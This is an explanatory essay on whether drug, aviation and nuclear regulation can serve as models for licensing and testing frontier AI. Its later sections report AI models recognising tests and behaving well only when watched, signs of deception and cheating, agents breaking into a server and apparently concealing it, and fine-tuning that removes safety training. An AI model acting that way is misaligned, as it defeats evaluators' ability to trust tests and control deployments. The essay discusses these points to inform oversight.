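# Drug, aviation and nuclear regulation as models for regulating AI

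## The three kinds of regulation and the scientists who cite them

In the United States a company needs a federal agency's approval to sell a new medicine, put a new type of airliner into service or start up a nuclear power plant, but a company that builds a new AI model decides for itself when to release it. Since 2023 several well-known people in the field have called for that to change, usually citing the older industries as models. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who did much of the early research behind modern AI, and Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, cite the rules for medicines. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, cites the rules for aircraft. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, cites several industries and has looked to nuclear power for numerical limits on risk.

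To build the kind of AI model these scientists worry about, engineers feed a very large body of data through a network of adjustable numbers instead of writing the program line by line. A training procedure changes the numbers a little at a time until the output improves. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, describes the result as a black box because anyone with access can look at the numbers, but they are largely impossible to understand.

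A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and firms build it into many different products, so one model may draft letters in an office program and answer medical questions in an app. (Russell uses "general-purpose AI" for a machine that matches or exceeds people in every relevant respect, but European law uses the looser sense given here.) A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, so last year's frontier model may not be one today. Lawmakers who want a fixed line often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train the model, and a common legal threshold is 10^25 FLOP. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second would need more than 300 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand such chips working without pause would need about twelve days. Training compute is an attractive measure because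 a developer knows the figure before anyone has tested the model. But it measures the computation used rather than the model's abilities, and a more efficient developer can get the same abilities with less computation.

### The three agencies

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medicine, and for which illness. Before testing a drug on people, the company must file its laboratory and animal results and its plan for human trials with the agency. The company then runs the trials, usually in three phases with more patients in each, and FDA staff judge whether the results show the drug to be safe and effective for the stated use. Amodei writes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through this process. Once a drug is on sale, the FDA collects reports of side effects and can require new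 warnings or withdraw its approval.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether an aircraft design meets the agency's published airworthiness standards, which cover matters such as structural strength, engine failure and evacuation. A manufacturer can build and fly prototypes during the review, but airlines cannot carry passengers in the aircraft until the FAA has issued a type certificate for the design. The FAA issues separate certificates for the factory and each aircraft built there, and it also certifies pilots, mechanics and airlines. Once a type is in service, the agency can order every operator to inspect or replace a part, and it can ground the whole fleet.

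The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a company may build and run a civilian nuclear plant. The company needs the agency's permission before it pours concrete for the reactor. NRC staff review the design, the site, possible accidents, the emergency plans and the operator's competence. A first operating licence lasts up to forty years and can be renewed, and the NRC keeps inspectors at each working plant. The agency also licenses hospitals, universities and firms that hold radioactive material.

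The NRC gets involved before a reactor is built, the FDA before anyone takes a drug, and the FAA before the public boards an aircraft. For AI, the equivalent stages would be the start of a training run and the release of the finished model. Most of the proposals concern release. Russell also told Congress that it should license AI providers and register AI systems, possibly including large training runs, which is closer to the NRC's practice.

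### Rules before harm and rules after it

The FDA, FAA and NRC can each block a product or activity before it harms anyone. The FDA allows or forbids the sale of a product based on the results of the firm's tests. The FAA certifies that a design meets published technical standards. The NRC licenses a named operator to carry on an activity under conditions, and it can revoke the license. In each case the firm bears the burden of proof, so the product stays off the market if the evidence is inconclusive.

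The alternative is to let firms sell freely and act afterwards. Under liability, an injured person sues and a court makes the firm pay. Under recall, the maker or a regulator pulls a product that has already been sold. Liability has the advantage that nobody has to guess in advance which products will do damage, and a firm that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them. Liability fails when victims cannot trace the harm to its maker, when the damage exceeds everything the firm owns, or when money cannot repair it. Hinton's example is thalidomide, a drug of the 1950s that caused severe birth defects. He told the Guardian that releasing a drug and suing later had proved the wrong approach, and that the big technology companies are asking for the same treatment, according to Tom's Guide's *We would have been better off never developing it*.

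Amodei favours checks before release, but his essay sets out the case against them fairly. Regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, a point he credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, that people can seldom anticipate what a technology will do until it is too late to manage it easily. This is a problem for lawsuits as well as for checks before release, because regulators know least before release, and by the time of a lawsuit the technology is already in wide use. In *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official record of a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing in July 2023, Amodei warns that developers cannot easily detect all of a model's bad behaviours without first deploying it widely, which is what creates the risk. Drug regulators face a milder form of this problem, since a side effect that strikes one patient in fifty thousand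 will most likely not appear in a trial of three thousand.

That is a good reason for the older agencies to keep powers over products they have already approved, and most of the people who cite those agencies want both kinds of rules. Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer at the University of Montreal, asked senators in July 2023 for licences, independent audits and liability. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, included licensing for companies doing high-risk AI work among his preferred rules, while Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, emphasised the right of Americans to sue AI companies. Russell's proposal falls between licensing and lawsuits. *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can’t agree* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he proposed red lines, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves or hack into other computers, with immediate removal from the market and a fine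 of 10% of annual revenue for a breach. Such rules take effect after release, but they can be enforced before anyone is harmed.

### Who has cited which agency

The earliest dated example comes from a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law on 16 May 2023. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) lists three witnesses: Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Marcus, the only academic. Senator John Kennedy asked them what two or three reforms they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Marcus first proposed a safety review "like we use with the FDA" before widespread deployment, as quoted in *Some quotes from Tuesday’s Senate hearing on AI*. He then proposed a nimble monitoring agency, which Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing* reports he wanted to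 be able to call back flawed systems.

On 25 July 2023 the same subcommittee heard from one company head, Amodei, and two academics, Bengio and Russell. Amodei compared the AI models of the near future to cars and airplanes, which are useful but can kill if badly designed or misused. He wanted new models to pass safety tests before release, some of them run by third parties and by national security experts in government. Russell said in his spoken statement that predictability is as essential for safe AI as for an airplane's autopilot. He made the broadest version of the comparison in his written testimony. There he wrote that governments have regulated the risks of nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and sandwiches reasonably well, all on the principle that a provider must show that a product meets stated safety criteria before selling it.

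At the CogX festival in London on 12 September 2023, Russell asked the audience whether they would board a plane that nobody had tested, and added: "Even sandwiches are much more regulated than AI systems." The sandwich comparison became famous, and his written testimony gives its basis: food safety experts had assured him that far more regulations cover sandwiches (ingredients, hygiene, storage, labelling and so on) than AI systems. The comparison is fair as a count of rules, since AI had almost none at the time, but it is a weaker precedent for approval before sale. No American agency tests a café's new sandwich before the café may serve it. Health authorities license the premises, inspect the kitchen and close it if they have to. Regulating AI the same way would mean licensing developers and inspecting them regularly, without a decision on each model.

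For almost three years after that hearing, Amodei asked for less regulation than he had there. He writes that Anthropic concluded that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, and that binding rules might impose pointless paperwork and still miss the real dangers. The company instead backed transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. On 10 June 2026 he called for mandatory testing again, after concluding from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, that frontier models now threaten cybersecurity. In his essay he calls cars, airplanes and drugs the best analogy for the present, treats the FAA as the agency to copy, and says the most powerful systems may soon look more like nuclear materials that someone could turn into a weapon.

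In October 2026 Hinton said on a podcast that a drug company has to do about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA, and that this "seems like the very least we should have for AI", according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*. In the Guardian interview, which Libnanews' *AI* dates to 3 November, he asked for statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm, which is more than evidence that it is safe.

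Of these speakers, Marcus, Bengio, Russell and Hinton speak as academics (Hinton worked at Google until 2023), while Amodei runs a company that the rules would bind. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. In 2023 Hawley used much of his questioning time to ask Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, which the press put at $300 million for at least 10 percent. A speaker's interest is a reason to look harder at the details of his proposal, especially at which firms could afford to comply, but it does not settle whether the proposal is right. Here the academics, who have less to gain, ask for much the same thing. They are all experts in AI or the study of the mind, but none made a career in regulating drugs, aircraft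 or reactors, so they have more authority on the danger than on the remedy.

### Three claims that a comparison can make

People who say that AI should be regulated like drugs, aviation or nuclear power may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that somebody outside the company should check a powerful model before its release. A stronger claim is that governments should copy a particular institution, including its powers and methods, such as the FDA's phased trials or the FAA's certificates. The most specific claim is that the same numerical standard should apply to AI. For example, if nuclear regulators keep the yearly chance of a serious accident below some figure, AI developers should have to show that their systems stay below it too.

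Someone can support a check on AI without wanting to copy the rest of an existing regulatory system. Amodei comes close to this position on drug regulation. He wants outside tests for AI, but in the same essay he complains that the FDA's slow pipeline rests on pessimistic assumptions and will become overloaded when AI starts to produce many new drugs. A seven- or eight-year process would be absurd for a model that its maker replaces within months, which is a strong objection to copying the FDA but not to requiring some check. Amodei's appeal to the FAA is also selective, because his proposal would let private organisations do the testing under government authorisation. Hinton asks only for "something like" the FDA, and reports of his November interview disagree on whether he meant a national or an international body. Russell's 2023 testimony can hardly be a request to copy one system, because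 the four industries he cites are each regulated differently.

Other objections are to the check itself. Taylor's report from CogX quotes Alex Younger, a former head of the British intelligence service MI6, who warned that laws are often out of date by the time they pass and that countries that make innovation too difficult will come to depend on China. Roeland Decorte, an AI start-up founder, doubted that regulators would ever have the expertise to know what is in an individual algorithm. If Decorte is right, it hardly matters which agency a government copies or which number it picks, because no official could tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

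Russell concedes part of this. He told the senators that nobody yet knows how to write a useful safety criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence. This seems to weaken only the claim about numbers, but it can also undermine examination, since an examiner with no criterion has nothing to check against. Because Russell also holds that a provider who cannot show safety must not sell ("If that's not possible, so be it"), the result could be a ban on every advanced model. To avoid this, he would begin with requirements that a regulator can state now: a system must not copy itself, break into other computers, defame real people or give guidance on biological weapons. He admits that a system could meet all of them and still do harm.

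## Approval before sale: the drug model

In 2023 Gary Marcus proposed more than the safety review he asked for at the Senate hearing that May. In TIME's *In the Rush to AI, We Can't Afford to Trust Big Tech*, he wrote that independent scientists should get access to new systems before their wide release, as part of an evaluation resembling a clinical trial. He told TechCrunch that a company planning a wide release should run a trial first, and he called Meta a little careless for letting its language model LLaMA out. Later, in response to senators' written questions, Marcus (2023) wrote in *Replies to Senate Queries* that companies making generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) should pay for their own inspections, such as random or periodic audits, and that the rules would need enforcement mechanisms. Together with the agency he wanted, which could recall flawed systems,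 these measures come close to the FDA's mix of powers.

Hinton argued for the drug model on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* on 6 October 2026. *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that he had just attended a closed briefing for US senators. The briefing persuaded him that companies should have to prove AI products safe before selling them, as drug makers do. He came away slightly more hopeful about politicians, though he pointed out that the senators who attend such meetings are the ones already worried about AI. Financial Express quotes him as saying there is "a year or two before everything gets much worse", which he called a guess.

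In October, Hinton wanted proof of safety. In November, he asked for evidence of more good than harm, which is closer to the FDA's test. The FDA can approve a chemotherapy drug that makes most patients ill, because untreated cancer is worse. By the same reasoning, a regulator could approve an AI model with a known danger if its benefits were large enough, whereas a requirement to prove safety would keep that model off the market. Marcus also spoke of balancing risks and benefit, in testimony quoted in *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024).

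### How a medicine reaches the pharmacy

Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, the US government could inspect and remove medicines only once they were on sale, so a doubtful product stayed in the shops until officials had a case against it. In the 1930s, an elixir of sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people, including children. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to apply to the FDA with proof of safety before marketing a drug. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, it also required proof of effectiveness.

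Hinton cites thalidomide as a lesson in releasing first and suing later, and the American case supports his argument more than he acknowledges. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) recounts that the FDA refused the drug after other countries had allowed it. The United States already placed the burden of proof on the maker, so the company's failure to satisfy a reviewer was enough to keep the drug out of pharmacies, and the agency did not have to prove that it caused birth defects.

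Today a company registers a compound as an Investigational New Drug before testing it on people. Through this filing, the agency also learns that the trials exist, which makes it much harder for a company to run several and submit only the one with favorable results. Carpenter and Ezell note that many pivotal trials still go unreported.

Phase I tests for basic toxicity, usually in a few dozen healthy people. Phase II tests the drug in patients, typically up to a few hundred, to find a dose and see whether the drug seems to work. Phase III enrols the largest groups, often up to about 3,000 patients, and usually assigns them at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment. Each phase begins only after acceptable results in the smaller one before it. This gradual expansion is probably the easiest part of the drug model to copy for AI, because a developer can open a model to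 a few testers, then some customers, then everyone, and stop at any point.

Before a trial, the company and FDA staff agree on its end points, the outcomes that will count as success. The natural end point for a cancer drug is survival, but that can take years to measure, so the agency often accepts a surrogate end point, such as a shrinking tumour, that tends to correlate with survival. Carpenter and Ezell write that in some areas of medicine most or all new drugs now win approval on surrogates, and that experts still argue over whether this is wise. Every laboratory test of an AI model is also a surrogate, and nobody has yet shown which test scores correlate with which real-world harms.

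The company then submits a new drug application, a very large file of trial results, manufacturing data and the proposed label. FDA reviewers analyze the data themselves and sometimes reach a different conclusion. The agency approves the drug for the stated use or refuses it.

After approving a drug, the FDA often orders further studies, known as phase IV trials, and it inspects factories. It also collects reports of side effects and searches electronic health records for patterns that nobody has reported.

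### A required test joined to a veto

Carpenter and Ezell call this approval regulation and define it by two powers. The regulator makes a firm test its product before taking the next step, such as selling it, and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take that step. Many rules include only one of these powers. For example, a city that charges a fee for a trading licence controls entry without asking for any tests.

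The FDA's power to block sales improves drug trials. A company that cannot sell a drug until its trials satisfy the FDA has to run them the way the agency wants, so the agency can set end points, check records and tighten methods as the science advances. Fines for sloppy testing would do less, since AI Now observes that rich technology firms often treat fines as a routine budget item. The trials also improve the FDA's decisions, because without trial data officials would have to approve or refuse drugs by guesswork.

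Companies also test more than they otherwise would. If a firm would launch a drug it thought 70% likely to work, but the FDA wants something nearer 95%, the firm has to run more trials first. Carpenter and Ezell attribute most of the cost of approval to these trials and little to the agency's decision, which fits Hinton's remark about a billion dollars' worth of work. Small firms may struggle to pay for the trials, which is part of the wider argument over delay and capture.

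A drug company needs the regulator's approval for each new drug. It earns most from its newest products, partly because of patents, so even a rich company has reason to behave well toward the regulator. If this holds for AI, the effect might be stronger, because a developer that replaces its best model every few months would need the regulator's consent several times in the period a drug company takes to test one medicine.

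The record after approval suggests that much of this good behaviour depends on the veto. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study by Moore and Furberg of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, for which companies had made 85 commitments to carry out further studies. Five years later they had fulfilled 26 of them (31%) and submitted another 8 for the agency's review. These figures cover only one year's approvals, and some of the missing studies may have been late rather than abandoned, but the likely reason for the shortfall is that the companies already had approval. The FDA could still threaten to withdraw a drug, but AI Now reports that the agency's power drops markedly once a product is in commercial use. An AI regulator that allowed a model's release on the promise of later tests should expect something similar, and most models would be obsolete within five years.

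Disclosure rules, by contrast, only require developers to report information. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Donald Trump revoked in 2025, made developers of the most powerful models report certain test results to the government. A developer could report alarming results and still release the model immediately. The EU's AI Act goes further. According to Libnanews, Article 55 requires makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. They still don't need permission to release a model.

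Conformity assessment looks more like approval, because it happens before sale. The AI Act will require it for high-risk systems such as software that sorts job applicants. The maker checks the system against set requirements, often with no official involved, and may sell it once it meets them. The FDA, by contrast, will reject a drug if a trial shows that it does not work, even if the company followed every rule in running the trial.

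Inspection, the regime for Russell's sandwiches, differs from approval, and the FDA does both. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft of the argument, Carpenter (2024) notes that the agency mostly inspects food rather than approving it.

### Which conditions frontier AI meets

Approval works for medicines partly because of the nature of medicines and their makers. Carpenter and Ezell list six such conditions and argue that frontier AI meets none as fully as drugs do.

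| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can say what it is approving | A molecule, which the law defines | Doubtful, since developers and customers keep altering models |
| The regulator knows which firms are involved | One sponsor files for each drug | Mostly, for the original developers; much less for firms that adapt or deploy models |
| Tests can find and measure the risks | Known harms with established statistics | No, for the gravest harms |
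| The regulator can see the testing | Registered trials involving outside doctors and statisticians | Mostly not; developers test in private |
| The regulator can see development | Hard to hide a medicine from doctors and insurers | Partly; the largest training runs need big data centres |
| The industry and professions help enforcement | A manageable number of firms, with doctors, hospitals and insurers | Few frontier developers, and few professions around them |

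Apart from the problem of deciding what to approve, Carpenter and Ezell worry most about measuring risk and enforcing testing. Drug reviewers routinely look for liver damage because the liver has to process so many medicines, and they know from decades of research how often the damage occurs and what it leads to. AI testers have no comparable list of likely harms, and they have no probabilities for some of the harms they fear.

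The usual substitute is red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into misbehaving. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that regulators use to check whether banks would survive bad scenarios. Before 2008, those scenarios did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. AI Now adds that companies usually choose the methods and measures for their own red-teaming, and that red-teaming looks for faults but doesn't test whether the product does any good. A regulator could set the tests itself instead of leaving them to the company, but it would need staff. Carpenter and Ezell count over 60,000 bank examiners in American government agencies in 2022, and there is no workforce of that size for AI.

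AI comes closest to meeting the condition that there be few firms to regulate. Training a frontier model costs so much that few companies can do it, and the electricity, chips and data centres are hard to hide from the firms that supply them. Cheaper methods could let more companies train such models, and a laboratory in a country without approval rules could avoid them. Carpenter and Ezell think that international agreement would matter far more for AI than for drugs, since harm from a model can spread across borders. The history of drug regulation gives some reason for optimism, because European rules were once looser than American ones and Europe tightened its rules rather than the United States relaxing its own.

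Approval at the point of sale can also come too late for AI. A drug that fails its trials goes on a shelf, and anyone is unlikely to steal it for another use. But a thief can copy an AI model, and a model can do damage while its developer is still working on it. Financial Express reports that in 2026 a group of AI agents (models that act on a computer by themselves) broke into a server of the AI company Hugging Face while working on a task for OpenAI. Requiring approval before sale would not have prevented this, because no sale was involved. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether a regulator should also have to approve large training runs or the data centres that house such models.

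They conclude that the conditions for approval may not exist yet, but they say explicitly that this does not prove approval is impossible. Laws created some of these conditions for drugs. Regulators can see drug trials because firms must register them, and can tell one new drug from another because statutes define the term. Drug companies have departments that deal with the FDA because the FDA exists. A government could create registration and record-keeping for AI in the same way, and fairly fast. It is less clear that a government could create a good test for a rare and terrible harm through legislation.

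### Approval as a source of knowledge

AI Now's report gives the best reason to think that approval before sale could work for AI, at least in part. It draws on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who sat on the project's advisory council and argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. In 1938, critics could have made much the same objection to approving medicines that they often make to approving AI now, that regulators cannot approve something nobody understands.

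Without regulation, a company will do too little research into its product's dangers, because the research costs money, may uncover something that hurts sales, and may help competitors who paid nothing for it. An approval rule requires every company to do this research before it can sell its product, so none is put at a disadvantage to its competitors. A 2007 law also requires the FDA to publish the analysis behind its approvals of new drugs, and requires companies to share some of their data with the public. Doctors, academics and rival firms can all build on this information. AI Now argues that lawmakers should design regulation to produce information as well as to keep products safe, and that AI urgently needs rules of this kind.

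The history cannot show exactly how much knowledge about drugs came from FDA regulation, because no one can observe a twentieth century without the agency, and plenty of that knowledge came from elsewhere. Carpenter and Ezell credit advances in pharmacology and statistics that happened alongside the regulation, and say that cancer research, especially at the National Cancer Institute, shaped the agency's idea of trials in phases. Scientists seem to have supplied the methods, while the approval rule made companies use them on every product at their own expense. An approval rule for AI could likewise bring much more money into testing and the study of models' inner workings, but it could not guarantee that researchers would find the methods they need. AI Now attributes some of AI's opacity to secrecy and poor incentives, which a rule can change, but acknowledges that researchers may be unable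 to answer other questions about these systems.

Carpenter and Ezell estimate that drug approval took most of a century to develop, with a disaster leading to each of its main steps. That timescale is a problem for Hinton in particular, who guesses that governments have a year or two. Carpenter and Ezell also point out a flaw in learning as one goes, which is that if the worst harm comes early, it may be irreversible.

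AI Now takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency, and it does not go as far as Hinton in supporting the drug model. It thinks approval best suits finished applications, whose makers claim a specific benefit that a tester can check. A company that sells software for reading X-rays, for example, says what the software is for. The maker of a general-purpose model seldom promises anything so definite, so a reviewer would have no obvious end point to test. For these models, AI Now suggests using financial regulation as a better guide and requiring developers to document how they built them and what data they used.

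To meet the second half of Hinton's request, that a model be shown to do more good than harm, a company would need evidence of harm and also evidence of benefit, which AI Now complains policymakers have mostly neglected. A randomised trial could supply evidence of benefit for one use at a time, by giving the model to some doctors or programmers and not to others. In a drug trial, though, the patients who take the drug get both its benefits and its side effects, so investigators can find both by following the same people. With AI, the harm may fall on somebody else, as when an employer benefits from hiring software and applicants bear its mistakes. A trial that followed ten thousand users of a coding assistant would miss the harm to a bank's customers if one user used it to rob the bank.

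### What a clean trial can rule out

Suppose a product harms each user with a fixed probability p, and a trial gives it to n people whose outcomes are independent. The chance that nobody in the trial is harmed is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p for which this chance is below 5%, so the largest p consistent with a trial in which nobody is harmed solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, (1 − p)^n is approximately e^(−pn), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so this largest p is about 3/n.

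If a drug harms no one in a trial of 3,000 patients, regulators can be 95% confident that it harms fewer than about 1 patient in 1,000. But a side effect that strikes one patient in 50,000 has only about a 6% chance of appearing even once in a trial of that size, and a company would need around 150,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing it. In practice, detecting harm is harder than these figures suggest, because many side effects look like ordinary illnesses. Some people in any large trial will have heart attacks with or without the drug, and only a comparison group can show whether the drug added to the number.

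If an AI model does no harm in 10,000 test runs, the same arithmetic puts the upper limit on its rate of harm at 3 in 10,000. A popular chatbot can get through a billion runs within days, and at that rate 300,000 of them would do harm. The true number could be zero, but a regulator who saw only the 10,000 clean runs could not rule out 300,000. Whether that is tolerable depends on the harm. Bad recipes in 300,000 runs would be a nuisance, while a single successful attack on a city's water supply would be a catastrophe.

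AI developers have one large advantage over drug companies here. Recruiting another 3,000 patients takes years and a great deal of money, while another million test runs take only computing time. Three million clean runs would lower the limit to 1 in a million, or 1,000 harmful runs in a billion. Lowering it to one expected harmful run in a billion would take about three billion clean runs. With so many runs, a program would have to judge the outputs, and if it missed a harmful answer, that run would be counted as clean.

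Increasing n does not fix the formula's assumption that the test runs are a fair sample of later use. Patients in a trial at least roughly resemble later patients, but the people who do most damage with an AI model do not behave like a random sample of users. They look for a request that gets round the safeguards, then send it repeatedly. A failure that occurs in one random run out of a billion could then occur in every run a determined attacker makes. Red-teaming is better suited to finding such requests because the testers are also searching for them, but it produces a list of faults, not a failure rate. The "very good statistical evidence" that Hinton asked for, as quoted by Tom's Guide, would therefore cover accidents in ordinary use much better than deliberate abuse.

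### Models that recognise a test

In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the real drug, because hope can change how patients feel and how doctors score them. The whole method relies on the drug having the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy, so only the people need to be blinded.

Some AI models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. A test question may look tidier than a real one, involve an invented company, or resemble published tests in the model's training data, and a model can pick up these patterns and respond differently without being conscious. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell listed this among several reasons to distrust test results, citing research suggesting that training might encourage advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in use.

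Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) covers the second International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and to which 100 experts contributed. The report warns that testing before release is getting harder because models are increasingly aware that people are studying them. Bengio told Transformer that several concerns had been only theoretical until the past year, and the article mentions early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances). The agents in the Hugging Face affair fit this description. According to Financial Express, they also appeared to be working on ways to hide that they had cheated on their task.

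A model's recognising a test spoils the results only if the model then behaves differently. A model that noticed every test and acted the same way regardless would be as easy to examine as a molecule. But an examiner who sees good behaviour cannot easily tell whether the model would behave the same way outside the test. This is worse than having too small a sample, because more runs do not help. If a model behaves well only in tests, 10 billion clean runs reveal no more than 10,000 about what it does elsewhere, and the 3/n formula gives a reassuring number that applies only in the laboratory.

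Regulators have already dealt with a product that could detect tests. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleaner during it, which researchers exposed by measuring exhaust on the open road. An AI regulator could likewise make tests harder to tell from ordinary use, or rely more on records of what models do after release, although those records can't inform the initial decision to release a model. Carpenter and Ezell also mention methods for studying a model's internal workings, which might reveal a difference between testing and ordinary use that its answers conceal. Researchers have mostly tried these methods on small models, and Carpenter and Ezell leave open whether the methods are useful for large ones.

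When a model can recognize that it is being tested, good results become much less trustworthy, but bad results are affected far less. A model that gives dangerous help or lies to its testers has shown that it can do so, whether or not it knew it was being tested. Entrepreneur reports that OpenAI held back a new model in the autumn of 2026 after tests found that it was deceptive and acted outside the limits users had set. A regulator with a veto could have refused the model on the same evidence. It would have been much harder for the regulator to judge a model that passed, because the model might have behaved well only because it recognized the test.

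## What would be approved: a model, a product or a use

The FDA approves a drug as one molecule for one stated condition. Carpenter and Ezell use the term "regulated unit" for what a regulator approves, and they think that in medicine it is the molecule more than the company. A molecule suits this role because it stays the same. A company that alters it has a new drug, so it is clear when the company must apply again. Reviewers can pool a liver failure in one hospital with a recovery in another because both are evidence about the same substance. An inspector can also take a pill from a pharmacy and confirm in a laboratory that it contains what the company tested.

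Reviewers use the stated condition to decide which patients to study and how much harm to tolerate, but it does not bind doctors. Once a drug is on sale for epilepsy, a doctor may prescribe it for migraine, which is called off-label use. By then the FDA has checked the drug's chemistry, factory and common side effects, but not whether it helps with migraine. The doctor judges that, and can be sued for judging badly. Insurers can also refuse to pay. The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, a January 2024 memo, describes doctors and insurers as a second line of defence for when the regulator has not been rigorous enough.

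A general-purpose model has no equivalent of the condition a drug is approved to treat. If its developer declared one use, such as drafting letters, almost everything people do with the model would be off-label, with no doctor between the model and the user. If the developer declared none, reviewers would have no benefit to weigh against the harms. Off-label use is weak support for approving a model once and letting people use it as they like, because medicine can leave the use open only by having licensed professionals control it.

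### Where to put the check

The memo came out of a short deliberation among former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists, who did not always agree. It calls "an FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and recommends asking which FDA methods fit each point in the AI supply chain. Like AI Now's later report, it concludes that these methods fit finished applications best.

A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other firms build products on. According to the memo, approval at this level would face "potentially intractable challenges", because testers would have to identify every possible harm in advance. The AI Now Institute wants documentation for these models, which would at least help people reviewing an application built on one to understand the underlying model.

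Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop want a check on the foundation model as well. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published their report *Safe before sale* in 2023. Stein told Justin Hendrix in an interview that they avoided the word "frontier" because a moving frontier is hard to define. They argue that risk can enter at any point between the first design decisions and the customer, and that the FDA watches a product over that whole span. They compare some present or future foundation models to the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, Class III, because both are new, risky and poorly understood.

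Dunlop's main complaint is that the burden of proof fell on Britain's AI Safety Institute, which had secured early access to models but had to find the dangers itself. He thinks developers should have to show that their models pose none. He and Stein would give a central body the expertise to oversee foundation models and let existing regulators approve applications in their own sectors.

The memo's experts and the two researchers largely agree about applications, but they differ over what to do with the underlying model when nobody can list its harms. Stein concedes that the FDA's methods work mainly for risks that clinical trials can discover, which is close to the memo's objection. Dunlop treats the lack of standards as a reason to build up expertise in one place, and points out that the FDA learned its job through contact with companies seeking approval. Regulators also have a practical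 reason to examine the model itself, because firms that build on it often lack the expertise and proprietary information to test it properly, as Carpenter and Ezell note. Separate reviews of five hundred products could all miss a flaw that the products inherit from the same model.

*Certified Safe* (2024) places the check even earlier. It sketches a hypothetical Federal AI Administration, modelled mainly on aircraft certification, that would approve the model itself but not the products others build on it. The agency would make a decision at each of five stages.

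| Stage | What the developer provides | What the agency decides |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The training compute it expects to use | Whether the project needs certification |
| Before training | The design, a timetable, predicted abilities, safety measures and data-centre security | Whether training may start |
| Training | Test results from intermediate versions and a plan for the final tests | Whether training may continue, and what the finished model must pass |
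| Final testing | Results, with an argument that the model meets each requirement | Whether the developer may deploy it, and in what setting |
| After release | Incident reports and notice of changes | Whether the approval stands |

The agency would compare the predictions with the intermediate versions, and could pause the run if, for example, a model a third of the way through training already equalled the best existing ones. The final approval would name the settings in which the developer may offer the model, such as a public website, and every other deployment would be illegal. A developer whose model failed a requirement could ask for a narrower setting instead of changing the model. In effect, the agency would approve a model for a setting, much as a drug regulator approves a molecule for a condition. But a setting determines only who can reach the model and how, and does not restrict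 what they do with it.

### A fine-tuned copy

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model to write in its house style, and a criminal might do it to remove the model's refusals. *Certified Safe* cites work by Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish in which fine-tuning efficiently undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B. Both the law firm and the criminal end up with a file that differs from the approved one. The law firm needs its own approval if the law treats every altered file as a new model, but the criminal's copy is already approved if the law treats every descendant as the same model.

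Approving applications works well for the law firm, because the firm can say what its tool is for and a reviewer can check it. But the criminal will never apply for approval. The check on the original model that Stein and Dunlop propose adding does not solve this problem, because the danger appears only after the model has passed.

*Certified Safe* partly answers this by having testers try to draw out the model's worst behaviour with whatever methods people will have in the planned setting. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, the testers would have to fine-tune it too. This standard is demanding for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because they would have to remain safe after strangers had tried to remove their safeguards. Carpenter and Ezell mention research into models that resist harmful modification, but leave open how far such methods can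 go.

Under the proposal, any fine-tuning by the developer during certification would mean repeating a large representative sample of the tests. This would check whether the two versions behave alike rather than whether their files are identical, which is more useful but gives a less certain answer, because a sample of tests can miss a behaviour that changed.

### The same model with tools

Scaffolding is software around a model that improves its performance without changing its parameters. It may put the same question to the model many times and keep the best answer. It may also give the model a web browser and permission to run programs, which turns it into an agent. A model that could previously only explain how to break into a server might then be able to do it. Because the model itself is still the one the regulator approved, a rule triggered by changes to the model would not apply.

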